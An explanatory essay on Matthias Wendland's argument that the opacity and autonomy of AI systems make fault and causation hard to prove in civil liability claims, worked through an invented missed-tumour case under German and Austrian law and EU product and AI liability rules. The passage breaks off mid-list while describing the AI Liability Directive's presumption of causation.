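# Matthias Wendland on civil liability for damage caused by AI systems

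## Wendland's work and the three grounds of liability

Matthias Wendland is a professor of civil law who studies civil liability for damage caused by artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Civil liability is the duty to compensate another person for harm. It is separate from criminal punishment and from the safety rules that public authorities enforce. In a civil case, an injured person (the claimant) sues somebody (the defendant), and the outcome often depends on facts that the claimant has to prove. Wendland thinks some of those facts are impossible to prove in practice when nobody can follow the workings of a self-learning system, so a person with a legally valid claim may be unable to enforce it.

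Wendland holds the chair of Civil Law and the Law of Digital Transformation at Oldenburg. He also heads the master's programme in information law and, according to the University of Oldenburg's page *Vice-President for Digitalisation*, has a seat in the university's leadership. The university's notice *Matthias Wendland appointed* gives his previous post as a professorship at Graz, which covered civil and business law as well as the law of information and data. Its profile *Prof Dr Matthias Wendland LL.M. (Harvard)* lists studies in Berlin, Leuven and Massachusetts, a master's degree from Harvard Law School, and a period as a court mediator at the district court in Quincy, Massachusetts. His doctoral thesis (Munich, 2015) was on mediation and civil procedure. His habilitation of 2016, the second thesis that traditionally qualifies a German scholar for a chair, was on freedom and fairness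 in contracts. This background may explain why his worry about AI is largely about proof. He calls this part of his research *Algorithmenhaftung*, liability for algorithms.

### What he has written on liability

Wendland's published statements on the subject are few, and most are short. He sets out his position in only one, an interview with the law faculty of the Universität Graz, which had just appointed him. The interview is undated, but in it he mentions teaching "in the current summer semester" and a symposium planned for October. The programme, Universität Graz's *Theorie- und evidenzbasierte Politik* (2021), lists the symposium for 8 October 2021, with Wendland as its organiser. The interview therefore dates from the spring or summer of 2021, before the European Commission proposed its two directives on liability in September 2022.

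Wendland's longest text that touches on liability grew out of the same symposium. He wrote it with Anna Polzer and Stefan Thalmann, both specialists in business information systems at Graz, as a chapter on the certification of AI for Wendland, Eisenberger and Niemann's *Smart Regulation* (2023). Its discussion of liability mostly concerns company directors who rely on an AI forecast that turns out wrong, which is a different matter from a patient's claim against a hospital. Austrian company law requires directors to act with the care of a diligent manager and on adequate information. If they do, the business judgement rule leaves them wide discretion; if they don't, they owe the company compensation. The chapter is good evidence of how Wendland thinks about opaque systems and duties of care, but only indirect evidence of how he would treat an injured stranger's claim.

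In the Universität Graz research profile *Soll Künstliche Intelligenz entscheiden?* (January 2022), Wendland observes that algorithmic processes increasingly replace human decisions, while legal, economic and political action presupposes human responsibility. A portrait of him as the university's researcher of the month opens with the question of who takes responsibility when algorithms decide, and mentions joint work with bioinformaticians on medical AI. He has also talked about trust in AI on a podcast of the university. In October 2025 he lectured at the Medical University of Graz on bringing clinical AI into use. The announcement on the University of Oldenburg's page *Chair of Civil Law and the Law of Digital Transformation* gives the regulation of medical devices and the EU's AI Act as the framework. Those rules govern what a hospital or manufacturer may put into service and do not cover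 compensation.

His recent legal writing is on other subjects. The publications that the chair announces for 2024 and 2025 are commentaries on standard contract terms and on European civil procedure. The commentary on civil procedure is more than 120 pages long and includes the rules for taking evidence across borders. A further conference volume, Niemann, Wendland and Zollner's *Smart Regulation* (2024), is about real-time data. Searches by his name and by his ORCID researcher identifier (0000-0002-1834-9361) found no text of his on the revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, or on the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025.

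### His position in the interview

Wendland says his research centres on liability for the use of AI, particularly in medical diagnosis and treatment. He chose medicine because health care is among the fastest-growing fields of application. Unlike conventional technology, he says, an AI system can develop its own models, learn by itself and adapt its "behaviour" (his quotation marks), so nobody can predict or check how it will behave in future.

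Wendland sees the "black box effect" as the obstacle to attributing a system's malfunction to a person and enforcing a claim. He says it makes proving fault and tracing causal chains impossible in practice (*faktisch unmöglich*). In the printed interview, he attributes this to the algorithms' "lacking opacity", evidently a slip for lacking transparency. He adds that there are efforts at European level towards a harmonised liability regime for algorithms, and that there are also preventive methods, including explainable AI, which shows which inputs or features led a system to its output.

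Wendland's word *faktisch* ("in practice") means that the patient has a legal claim but cannot establish it. He supports this in two sentences, without discussing any court case or saying whether the patient should sue the doctor, the hospital or the developer, or which form of liability he would prefer. "Impossible" is a strong word for so brief an argument, and whether his conclusion holds depends a good deal on what a claimant has to prove.

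### Autonomy and opacity

His argument relies on two properties of AI systems, autonomy and opacity, which he conflates. A system is autonomous if it can produce outputs that no person specified in advance, and opaque if people cannot follow how it reached a given output.

In his lecture slides, *KI-Haftungsfragen*, the Darmstadt law professor Thomas Wilmer distinguishes an autonomy risk, where a decision that nobody could foresee leads to damage, from an opacity risk, where nobody can assign a cause to the faulty decision. He lists the training data, the programming, the system's self-programming, and "wrong learning" as possible causes under opacity. He also notes that an autonomous decision may not be reproducible, which matters to any expert witness who wants to rerun the system and observe the failure.

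The two properties often occur together because of how developers build these systems. In conventional software, as Polzer, Thalmann and Wendland explain in their chapter, a programmer writes all the logic as code, and a tester can in theory check each module for correctness. A machine-learning system derives its decision rules from data, and even its developers may not know what those rules are. But a system can be autonomous in the sense used here without being opaque. For example, a short decision tree learned from patient records contains rules that no person wrote, yet any doctor can read all of it.

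In liability cases, autonomy mainly makes fault hard to prove, since it is difficult to call a developer careless over an output that no careful developer would have expected. The main problem with opacity is proving causation.

### Burden of proof and causation

The burden of proof determines which party loses if the court cannot establish a disputed fact. The rule is needed because judges may not leave a case undecided when the evidence is unclear. In German and Austrian law, the claimant generally has to prove the facts the claim requires, and the defendant those that support any defence. A German judge must be convinced that a fact is true, whereas an English or American civil court would accept a probability slightly above one half.

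Causation is the link between what the defendant is responsible for and the damage. Courts first ask whether the damage would have happened anyway. If so, there is no causation. German and Austrian courts then exclude consequences so unusual that nobody could reasonably hold the defendant responsible for them.

Suppose an AI system rates a patient's scan as harmless, the doctor agrees, and a year later the patient turns out to have cancer. The patient says that earlier treatment would have saved her a major operation. The hospital replies that the tumour was already too advanced. If the medical experts cannot settle the point, the patient generally loses. Such disputes are much older than AI, but an opaque system adds another step to the causal chain, from the scan to the rating, which nobody may be able to reconstruct.

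### Fault, product and strict liability

Apart from any contract, a claimant can rely on three main grounds of liability. They differ in what she has to prove and who pays. The example of a pedestrian knocked down at a crossing can illustrate all three.

**Fault-based liability** arises only if the defendant caused the damage intentionally or carelessly. It is the default in both countries. In Germany the central provision is section 823 of the Civil Code. Wilmer's slides list its elements as they apply to AI: a breach of duty, an injury to a protected interest such as health or property, damage, proof of causation, and fault, which he puts as a question ("fault despite autonomy?"). A cyclist who looks at his phone, runs a red light and breaks the pedestrian's leg must pay if she proves that he rode carelessly and that the collision broke her leg. If he rode with due care, he owes her nothing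 under this rule, however badly she is hurt.

Wilmer lists several parties whose carelessness could count under this ground when AI causes damage: suppliers of data, developers, the firms that market and maintain a system, and users, who may themselves be the victims. The claimant has to show that a particular one of them did something wrong. Contract law helps only in some cases. A patient normally has a contract with her hospital or doctor, but seldom with the company that trained the software. Linardatos (2025), in *Digitale Dienste analog gedacht?*, a lecture on data services and product liability, says contractual liability is patchy because manufacturers, data services and users do not always have a contract with the person they injure. He adds that general tort law (the law of wrongs outside contract) depends on fault, which he identifies as a problem for AI systems, among others.

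**Product liability** is a manufacturer's liability for damage caused by a defective product, without proof of fault. If the cyclist was attentive and braked in time, but the brake cable on his new bicycle snapped, the pedestrian can claim compensation from the manufacturer. Under the German Product Liability Act of 1989, which is based on a 1985 European directive, she must prove her damage, the defect, and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The manufacturer is liable even if its quality control was excellent. An importer who brought the bicycle into the European Economic Area is liable in the same way.

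An engineer can usually find the defect in a broken brake cable by examining the ends under a microscope. A wrong output from a diagnostic system is weaker evidence of a defect, because even a very good system misses some tumours, and a single miss does not show that the product fell short of the safety that people may expect. Lawyers also disputed whether software on its own counted as a product under the 1985 rules. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, it does. Germany has been rewriting its statute accordingly. By March 2026 the government had a draft, and the chambers of commerce objected to parts of it in the Deutsche Industrie- und Handelskammer's *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

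**Strict liability** makes whoever controls a source of risk, such as a car, liable for the damage it causes, without proof of fault or a defect. The rationale is that whoever keeps a dangerous thing for their own benefit should bear the losses it typically causes. If a car hits the pedestrian in Austria, the Railway and Motor Vehicle Liability Act makes the car's keeper, usually its owner, liable. The pedestrian has to show who the keeper is and that the car's operation caused her injury. In practice, the keeper's compulsory insurance pays, within statutory limits.

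Austrian law already makes a car's keeper liable if an AI system steers it into an accident. The University of Graz uses this rule to introduce the research of Gregor Christandl, a private-law scholar there. The keeper can avoid liability by showing that the accident was unavoidable, but not if a defect or failure of the vehicle caused it. So it matters little to an injured pedestrian that nobody can explain why the steering software failed.

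Christandl's contrasting case, which is also the one Wendland focuses on, is a wrong cancer diagnosis by an AI system. No comparable statute covers it. In Germany, strict liability exists only where the legislature has created it for a particular danger. Austrian courts have sometimes extended it by analogy to other dangerous activities, but a program that reads scans is not an obvious candidate. One approach Christandl examines is a new strict liability for high-risk AI, which would put the patient in roughly the same position as the pedestrian.

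Until a legislature does that, the patient has to prove causation and either somebody's carelessness or a defect in the product. One of Wendland's two difficulties, proving fault, arises only if she can't rely on product or strict liability. The other, proving causation, arises on every ground but is smaller under strict liability, where she only has to connect her injury to the system's operation and doesn't have to explain its inner workings.

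## Why fault and causation are hard to prove

The argument in Wendland's interview with the Universität Graz has four steps:

1. An AI system learns and adapts by itself.
2. Nobody can therefore predict or check its future behaviour.
3. Its algorithms are also opaque.
4. This makes it impossible in practice to prove fault or trace causation.

In the German wording, the conclusion refers back only to the black-box effect, so it depends mostly on step 3. Steps 1 and 2 still matter, because a claimant who could predict or check a system would have some evidence even without understanding it.

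### Learning, predicting and checking

Step 1 fits the development of a system better than its use. Many medical systems learn only during training, after which the manufacturer keeps the model unchanged until the next update. The EU's AI Act also does not require an AI system to learn in use. Under its definition, quoted in Mayrhofer's *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions* (2025), a system "may" adapt after deployment. In a lawsuit, an expert can rerun an unchanged system on the same scan and will usually get the same rating, whereas one that has kept learning may have changed since the patient's examination.

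Step 2 is true of individual outputs. No one can predict which tumour a system will miss next, but a hospital can count how many it misses. In an invented example, a hospital tests a system on the MRI scans of 1,000 patients known to have had a tumour, and the system misses 50. Radiologists reading the same scans without it miss 80. Given the sample size, the system's true miss rate on such scans is probably between about 4 and 6.5 per cent. Doctors rely on similar figures for drugs whose workings they only partly understand.

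However, the figures hold only for scans like those in the test. Mayrhofer gives the example of an AI driver that handles the usual road signs better than a person, but has an accident in a new country because it doesn't know one of the signs. A human driver might have stopped and asked a pedestrian. A diagnostic system could fail in a similar way when the hospital buys a new scanner. Wendland is right that no test rules out surprises, but "nor checked" is too strong.

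### Fault is about what people did

Even a completely opaque system doesn't hide what the people around it did. Under German law, as Mayrhofer explains, a business has to select, instruct and supervise its staff carefully, and in principle the same applies to its technical devices, including AI. It must also coordinate the people and the devices. She writes that this coordination can fail when staff trust a system too much or ignore it when it is right. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, expects a business to do only what is possible and reasonable, not to prevent every risk.

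In 2018 the private-law scholar Hacker wrote in *Verhaltens- und Wissenszurechnung beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz* that the business or the manufacturer should regularly test the type of AI system in question under real conditions and respond to any errors found. They should test more often when injury is more likely or would be more serious. This work can leave records, such as test reports, staff instructions and error logs, which a court can read without understanding the model.

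That doesn't make fault easy to prove. Mayrhofer thinks it very difficult to determine whether a particular precaution makes joint decisions by humans and AI safer, and whether the gain is worth the effort. Wendland speaks only of proving fault, but sometimes nobody is at fault. A hospital may have taken every reasonable precaution and still have missed a tumour. The patient would then lose her claim even if the system were perfectly transparent and she had better access to evidence, so she would need a different ground of liability.

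### The missed tumour

Suppose the hospital starts using the system. The software rates every scan and a radiologist signs the report. The software misses some tumours, including that of the patient in the earlier example, who learned of her cancer a year later and needed a major operation. She sues the hospital.

She has to prove that the hospital or its staff made an error in treating her, that her health suffered, and that the error was the cause. In a contractual claim, the court then presumes fault, and the hospital has to disprove it. According to a statement by the medical lawyer Katzenmeier (2026) to the German parliament's health committee, the judge must be certain enough for practical purposes to set doubts aside, even if they can't be ruled out completely. Scientific proof isn't necessary, and purely theoretical doubts don't count. A lower standard applies to further losses that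 follow from an established injury, such as lost earnings.

Whether she wins depends on which error she alleges. To see why, suppose that radiologists also missed 30 of the 50 tumours that the system missed:

| | Radiologists found it | Radiologists missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System found it | 900 | 50 | 950 |
| System missed it | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

If she argues that the hospital should never have used the system, she will probably lose, since it misses fewer tumours than radiologists do. She would also struggle to prove causation, because radiologists would have found the tumour in only 20 of the 50 patients whose tumours the system missed. On these figures alone, there is a 40 per cent chance that a radiologist would have found hers.

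She could argue instead that the hospital combined its radiologists and the software badly. If a radiologist reads every scan independently, and the hospital follows up whenever either the radiologist or the software finds something, only 30 tumours in 1,000 go unnoticed. This takes more of the radiologists' time and produces more false alarms, so the court would have to decide whether it was reasonable to expect this of the hospital. But if the hospital allowed its radiologists only half a minute per scan because the software had already looked, she has a decent argument, and the evidence for it is in the staff instructions and rosters.

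Her best argument is that the tumour was plainly visible and the radiologist signed anyway. An expert can check this by looking at the scan, but the expert already knows there is a tumour to find. It would be fairer to have several radiologists read the scan blind, mixed in with other scans. If they all spot the tumour, it hardly matters why the software missed it, and the hospital has to answer for the radiologist it employs.

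She also has to prove that an earlier diagnosis would have spared her the operation, as in any case of late diagnosis, with or without AI.

Opacity is a much bigger obstacle if the patient sues the developer for choosing the training data carelessly. She would have to show that a system trained on better data would have flagged her scan. Testing this would mean training another system, and even then the result might differ for reasons unrelated to the data. Wendland's phrase "impossible in practice" fairly describes proving such a claim, at least for a patient with ordinary means.

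### Rules that already ease proof

German courts have long known that patients struggle to prove what went wrong, and over the decades they developed several rules in patients' favour. Since 2013, most of these rules have been in section 630h of the Civil Code. They are rebuttable presumptions, meaning the court treats a fact as established until the other side disproves it.

Under subsection 1, the court presumes an error if the injury came from a risk that the hospital could fully control. Malfunctioning equipment is a standard example. In her slides on medical liability, the lawyer Rütz (2017) says courts expect hospitals to provide regular maintenance, training and continuous monitoring, among other things. But she says the hospital doesn't guarantee that its devices will work, and isn't liable for manufacturing faults that nobody had noticed. If the hospital installed the software wrongly,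 the patient could probably rely on this presumption. The presumption is much less likely to apply when a properly installed system, known to overlook one tumour in twenty, misses one. Mayrhofer (2023), in *Außervertragliche Haftung für fremde Autonomie*, considers the risks of autonomy generally uncontrollable. If that is correct, the presumption helps patients less as systems become more autonomous.

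Three other presumptions could matter in the MRI case:

- If the patient's file doesn't record an essential step, such as the radiologist's own reading of the scan, the court presumes that it didn't take place (subsection 3).
- If the hospital left the reading to a doctor who wasn't qualified for it, perhaps because it trusted the software, the court presumes that the lack of qualification caused the injury (subsection 4).
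- If the error was gross, the court presumes that it caused the injury, provided it was of a kind that could have done so (subsection 5).

The presumption for gross errors is the most important in practice. Katzenmeier explains in *Beweislast* that an error is gross if it breaks elementary rules of treatment and is incomprehensible from an objective medical point of view. Signing a report without opening the scan might well qualify. The hospital would then have to prove that an earlier diagnosis would have made no difference, which it may be no better able to do than the patient. The Federal Court of Justice justifies the rule by the difficulty of reconstructing events after so serious an error. That reasoning is close to Wendland's concern, but the court ties the relief to the seriousness of the error, so the rule doesn't help a patient whose doctor made an ordinary mistake with an opaque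 system.

A similar rule applies to claims against manufacturers. In a 1968 case about a contaminated vaccine that killed thousands of chickens, the Federal Court of Justice held that once the claimant has proved that a defective product caused the damage, the manufacturer must prove that it wasn't at fault. In a claim against an AI developer, this removes much of the difficulty that Wendland sees in proving fault, but the patient still has to prove the defect and causation.

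A proposal by the health insurers' association AOK goes further and would let a patient prove causation by showing that it was more likely than not. Supporters say this would lead to fewer wrong judgments and make judgments easier to review. An expert opinion for the welfare association SoVD also suggests that the doctor should have to prove an error wasn't gross when there are concrete signs that it was.

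Katzenmeier opposes the lower standard. He thinks courts can seldom put a reliable number on such probabilities, and that a case shouldn't depend on the difference between 49.9 and 50.1 per cent. If probability were enough, he argues, it would be consistent to award only a matching share of the damages, and liability would then compensate people for exposure to a risk. He also fears higher insurance premiums in fields such as obstetrics. The MRI case partly supports his point about numbers. The test's precise figure of 40 per cent describes a group of 50 patients, and the patient's own scan is much better evidence. But the lower standard could settle the separate dispute over whether earlier treatment would have spared her the operation, where experts often can't say more than "probably".

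### Access to the model and its logs

Wendland could reply that even if the records exist, the patient doesn't have them. She is entitled to see her medical file, but it doesn't include the hospital's test reports and error logs, and the model belongs to a manufacturer who may not be a party to the case. She may not know which version of the software rated her scan. By the time she sues, the manufacturer may have updated the software several times, and an expert can't rerun the old version unless somebody has kept it.

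German procedure gives claimants some help. Courts don't expect patients to describe a medical error in technical detail, and they appoint the experts themselves. They can also order a party or, within limits, someone outside the case to produce documents. But the claimant has to identify the documents fairly specifically, which is hard if she has never seen the hospital's files, and Germany has nothing like the broad pre-trial discovery of American courts. This limited access to evidence was one reason for the EU's later plans on disclosure.

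This reply seems right, and it supports Wendland's conclusion better than his own reasoning does. It also explains the patient's difficulty differently. The patient has trouble proving the claim because other people hold the evidence, and they could hand it over. A court order would achieve little if the only problem were that nobody understands the algorithm.

### Should the hospital answer for the system as for an assistant?

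A hospital might let the system clear scans without human review, after careful testing and with good reason to trust it, and the system might then miss a visible tumour. If a radiologist had carelessly overlooked the tumour, the hospital would be liable under section 278 of the Civil Code, which makes a party to a contract responsible for the fault of the people it uses to perform the contract. The hospital couldn't defend itself by showing that it had chosen and supervised the radiologist well. Section 278 doesn't apply directly to the system, because the system isn't a person. Several scholars want to apply it by analogy, meaning that a court would extend the rule to a comparable case that the legislature hadn't provided for.

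Hacker gives the example of a cleaning robot that mistakes a tree-shaped table stand for a real tree further away, bumps into it and breaks a €500 vase. A cleaning firm would have to pay if an employee had done this, but if a vacuum cleaner explodes without warning, the customer normally has to turn to its manufacturer. Hacker thinks the robot should be treated like the employee if it acts adaptively and people rarely or never correct it. The firm can't fully control the robot, but can control it better than the customer can. A system that needs constant human supervision remains a tool, and the firm answers for the supervisor.

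Lohmann and Preßler's 2021 comparison of German and Swiss law, *Die Rechtsfigur des Erfüllungsgehilfen im digitalen Zeitalter*, reaches a similar result without grading autonomy. They see the risk as coming from delegation, since the customer neither chose nor controls whoever or whatever does the work. They argue that without the analogy, a business that promised a service would owe only good organisation once it handed the job to a machine, an outcome the legislature created section 278 to prevent. Other scholars, such as Schulz, regard AI risks purely as product risks, which would leave them with the manufacturer.

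Many opponents object that a machine can't be at fault because it computes whichever action scores best according to its training, so it can't be distracted or choose a worse action than it could have. Hacker replies that fault serves here to limit liability, and that asking whether the action would have been careless if a human had done it can limit liability too. Under this test, the business is liable if a careful person would have avoided the damage, as with the table, but not if a careful person would also have caused it, for instance by brushing against a sheet of foil that looks exactly like a stone wall. If the machine avoids a mistake that people make, there is no damage to compensate.

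Lohmann and Preßler think the objection rests on a misreading of section 278, even as it applies to humans. A hospital's employed surgeon isn't a party to the patient's contract and so can't, strictly speaking, be at fault for breaching it. Courts instead compare the surgeon's work with the standard of care the hospital promised, and they can do the same for software. In Lohmann and Preßler's example, a care robot leaves a nursing-home resident alone for a moment and she falls. The home is liable only if proper care required someone to watch her without interruption.

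Another objection is that courts would exceed their powers by applying section 278 to AI systems. The section refers to persons, who in law can have rights and duties. Grapentin and others argue that courts would in effect be granting AI systems legal capacity, a decision for the legislature. Lohmann and Preßler answer that an analogy treats two cases alike for one purpose only. The hospital would still be the patient's only debtor, and the software would acquire no rights or duties. Their answer is convincing on legal capacity, but whether courts should extend the section at all is still open to argument. Lohmann and Preßler themselves suggest an amendment that would apply the rule to any "technical application" used to perform a contract.

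The analogy would improve the patient's position. She would need only the scan and an expert to show that a careful radiologist would have seen the tumour. The hospital could not defend itself by showing that it had tested the system carefully, or that the system makes fewer mistakes on average than radiologists do. As Hacker points out, a lower error rate still leaves this victim with her loss. In the invented figures, the 20 patients whose tumours radiologists found would have a good chance of proving an error, and the other 30 would have a poor one.

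Even with the analogy, all of these patients would still have to prove that an earlier diagnosis would have helped. Section 278 also requires a contract or a similar relationship, which an unconscious emergency patient may not have. She would then have to rely on section 831, the equivalent rule in tort law. Under that section the court presumes that the employer was careless, but the employer can rebut the presumption, and Hacker expects that a business that has tested its AI properly will usually succeed.

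## How European law has tried to ease the victim's proof

Wendland mentioned European efforts in his 2021 interview without naming them. The most developed at the time was a European Parliament resolution that favoured strict liability. In September 2022, the Commission instead proposed two directives, one on defective products and one on fault-based claims over AI. Only the directive on products became law.

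### Strict liability for operators

On 20 October 2020 the Parliament voted by 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, to ask the Commission for a regulation on civil liability for AI, and attached a draft. Article 4 of the draft made the operator of a high-risk AI system liable for any harm the system caused. The operator couldn't avoid liability by showing that it had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. Its only defence was force majeure, an extraordinary event beyond its control. The draft also required the operator to have insurance, and capped compensation for death or injury at €2 million.

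The draft recognised two kinds of operator. A frontend operator has some control over the risks of running the system and benefits from its use, like the hospital in the MRI case. A backend operator continuously defines the system's features and supplies data and essential support, as the developer might. The patient could have claimed her full loss from either, without finding out which had been careless.

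This would have helped her only if an annex listed the program as a high-risk system. The criteria for listing included the severity and likelihood of harm and the system's degree of autonomy. A missed cancer is a severe harm, but the program is not very autonomous because a radiologist checks its ratings. For unlisted systems, Article 8 presumed the operator's fault. The hospital could rebut this presumption by showing that it had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed the updates. A well-run hospital would probably have managed this, leaving the patient little better off than under section 831 of the German Civil Code.

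The economist Steven Shavell gave the standard argument for strict liability in 1980. Under fault-based liability, a careful business doesn't pay for the accidents that happen despite its care, so it ignores them when deciding how much of an activity to do. Strict liability makes it pay for those accidents too. The argument is attractive for AI because courts would no longer have to work out which precautions were reasonable, a question that Mayrhofer considers very difficult. The operator would decide that instead, using its own logs.

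In the MRI case, however, strict liability could discourage hospitals from adopting the safer method. A car injures the pedestrian it hits, whereas a diagnostic program that misses a tumour fails to prevent an injury that the tumour causes. Suppose that 25 of the radiologists' 80 misses in the invented test were careless. A hospital that relied on radiologists would owe compensation to at most 25 patients. If it switched to the system and had to pay for every tumour the system missed, it would owe compensation to up to 50, even though it missed 30 fewer tumours.

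A legislature could avoid this by limiting liability to tumours that a careful radiologist would have found, but the patient would then have to prove that such a radiologist would have found the tumour, and the rule would lose much of its simplicity. Christiane Wendehorst, a private-law scholar in Vienna, argued in 2020 that strict liability suits physical dangers better than harms such as discrimination or economic loss. Misdiagnosis is hard to classify in this way because the injury is physical but the machine only supplies information.

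### Product liability for software

The revised Product Liability Directive still requires a defect but makes it easier to prove. Under Article 2(1) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), it applies to products that come onto the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which left products from 9 December itself under neither the new rules nor the 1985 ones, until the EU corrected the date in May 2026. A diagnostic system that came onto the market before 9 December 2026 stays under the old rules, and no article settles whether a major update brings it under the new ones.

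Germany has transposed the directive through a new Product Liability Act, which the Bundestag passed on 8 October 2026 and the government published in the Federal Law Gazette on 27 October, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Austria is late. Its justice ministry submitted a draft on 23 October and the consultation closed on 12 November, but on 4 December Januschewsky could find no government bill on the parliament's website. Under EU law, a claimant can't enforce an untransposed directive against a private company, so until Austria transposes it, a patient there has to rely on the Product Liability Act of 1988, which the courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible.

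Article 4(1) lists software among products, which ends the old dispute over whether it is one. A developer might still object that a rating is information, which the directive's preamble says is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper wasn't a defective product just because a column in it recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The objection looks weak in the MRI case, because the patient is complaining about the program that produced the rating, which is a product.

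### Defects in a system that keeps learning

Article 7(1) keeps the old test for a defect, which is whether a product provides the safety that people may expect, and adds any safety that the law requires. Gerhard Wagner, a private-law scholar in Berlin, argued in 2017 that courts should assess an autonomous system by its overall record, not by whether a person would have avoided the particular accident. By that standard, a program that misses 50 tumours where radiologists miss 80 is probably safe enough. The patient would need to show something more specific, for example that the program does much worse on scans from her hospital's type of scanner and that the instructions don't warn about it. Under Article 7(2), courts consider both the instructions and reasonably foreseeable use.

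Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release (Article 7(2)(c)). Suppose the system learns from its users' corrections and, two years later, misses 90 tumours in 1,000 instead of 50. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product came onto the market (Article 11(1)(c)). It loses this defence if the defect is due to software, or to a missing safety update, within its control (Article 11(2)), and the ability to supply updates is enough for control (Article 4(5)). So the system's autonomy gives the manufacturer little protection here, even though it makes fault hard to prove. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

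The manufacturer still has the development risk defence in Article 11(1)(e). It isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time of release or while it still controlled the product. But in 1995 the German Federal Court of Justice refused the same defence under the old Act to a company whose mineral water bottle had exploded, because the industry knew that bottles could have hairline cracks, even if no inspection could find every one. By the same reasoning, the developer of an opaque system who knows that it does badly on unfamiliar scanners can't rely on being unable to predict which scans it will get wrong.

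### Disclosure and presumptions

Under Article 9, a claimant who has made her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which helps if it would otherwise consist of several million lines of log files. The patient could ask for test results by scanner type, known errors and the version history. She may also have to disclose evidence herself if the developer shows a need for it.

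She still bears the burden of proof for the defect, the damage and the causal link (Article 10(1)), but five rebuttable presumptions can help her:

| Article | What the court presumes | On what condition |
|---|---|---|
| 10(2)(a) | The defect | The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence |
| 10(2)(b) | The defect | She shows a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage |
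| 10(2)(c) | The defect | She shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage |
| 10(3) | The causal link | The defect is established, and the damage is typical of it |
| 10(4) | The defect, the causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and she shows that what she alleges is likely |

Attaching a rating to the wrong patient's scan might be an obvious malfunction, but missing a tumour probably isn't if the program is known to miss one in twenty.

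Article 10(4) comes closest to Wendland's concern. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of technical complexity, and mentions causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. It adds that she doesn't have to explain the system's characteristics to show that proof is excessively difficult. But she must still show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and she needs data to do that.

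Suppose the developer's files show that, on scans from her hospital's scanner, the system misses 150 tumours in 1,000 instead of the usual 50. If the scanner problem only adds misses, it caused 100 of the 150, so there is a two-in-three chance that it caused the miss in her case. That should count as likely. If the system misses only 80 on that scanner, the problem caused 30 of the 80, or 37.5 per cent. The directive does not define "likely", but if it means more likely than not, she would fail.

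She might still win in this second case under Article 10(3). If the court accepts that the scanner problem is a defect, it presumes the causal link, because late diagnosis is a typical result of such a defect. The developer would then have to prove the opposite. German law normally requires full proof to rebut a statutory presumption, so a 62.5 per cent chance that the system would have missed her tumour anyway wouldn't be enough.

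The presumptions may also help with the last step, whether an earlier diagnosis would have spared her the operation. The causal link in Article 10 covers the whole chain from the defect to the damage, and the preamble treats complicated medical causation as a possible source of excessive difficulty. Expert testimony that an earlier diagnosis would probably have spared her the operation could therefore be enough against the developer. Against the hospital, the same testimony would usually fail unless the error was gross. The developer would thus face the lower standard of proof that Katzenmeier opposes for medical negligence.

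German industry dislikes much of this. In *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts wird kritisch gesehen* (2026), the Federation of German Industries (BDI) welcomed the absence of additional national burdens but criticised the extension to software. The DIHK, which represents the chambers of commerce, warned that collective actions, outside funding for lawsuits and incomplete rules on the burden of proof would put Germany at a disadvantage. A talk for medical technology companies by their trade association, BVMed (2026), also treats collective actions and outside funding as adding to the risk. On proof, the DIHK's complaint about Germany's disadvantage is only partly convincing, because Article 3 generally forbids member states to be stricter or more lenient than the directive. These rules therefore can't favour France over Germany, though they may favour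 countries outside the EU.

### The hospital that only uses the system

None of this helps the patient much if she sues the hospital. Article 8 makes manufacturers liable, and in some circumstances importers, distributors and a few others in the supply chain, but not a hospital that buys a diagnostic system and uses it on its patients.

The Court of Justice drew the same line under the 1985 directive. In *Dutrueux* (2011), a heated mattress with a faulty temperature control burned a 13-year-old boy during an operation at the university hospital in Besançon. The Court held that the directive didn't cover the liability of a hospital that had used the mattress but not manufactured it. French law could therefore make the hospital liable without fault, as it did. The revised directive also preserves national claims on other grounds (Article 2(4)(b)), and a negotiating text of the Council of the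 European Union gave warranty and fault as examples. German law has no rule like the French one for medical software, so the patient has to prove an error in her treatment, with the help of any national presumptions that apply.

A hospital can become a manufacturer by building a system for its own use (Article 4(10)(c)), or by substantially modifying somebody else's system outside the original manufacturer's control and then putting it into service (Article 8(2)). Retraining the program on the hospital's own scans might count as a substantial modification if it changed the program's performance in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment hadn't foreseen and increased the risk. Public funding would probably be no defence. In *Veedfald* (2001), the Court applied the old directive to a publicly funded Danish hospital service after a defective flushing fluid made by a hospital pharmacy ruined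 a donor kidney.

If the hospital is only a user, the patient can sue it alongside the developer. Under Article 13(1), the developer can't reduce its liability to her by pointing out that the radiologist should have noticed the tumour. But the disclosure duty in Article 9 covers only evidence at the disposal of the defendant in a product claim, so national procedure still governs disclosure of the hospital's own test reports, rosters and error logs.

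### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission's proposal for an AI Liability Directive, of 28 September 2022, was meant to make claims of this kind easier to prove while leaving national rules on fault in place. Under Article 3, a court could order the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence about it, even before a lawsuit had begun. The injured person had to make her claim plausible and normally had to have asked for the evidence and been refused. If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would presume that it had breached the relevant duty of care.

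Article 4 added a rebuttable presumption of causation, which had three conditions:

1. The defendant was at fault, because it had breached a duty of care directly intended to prevent the damage. The claimant had to prove this unless the court presumed it after a refusal to disclose.
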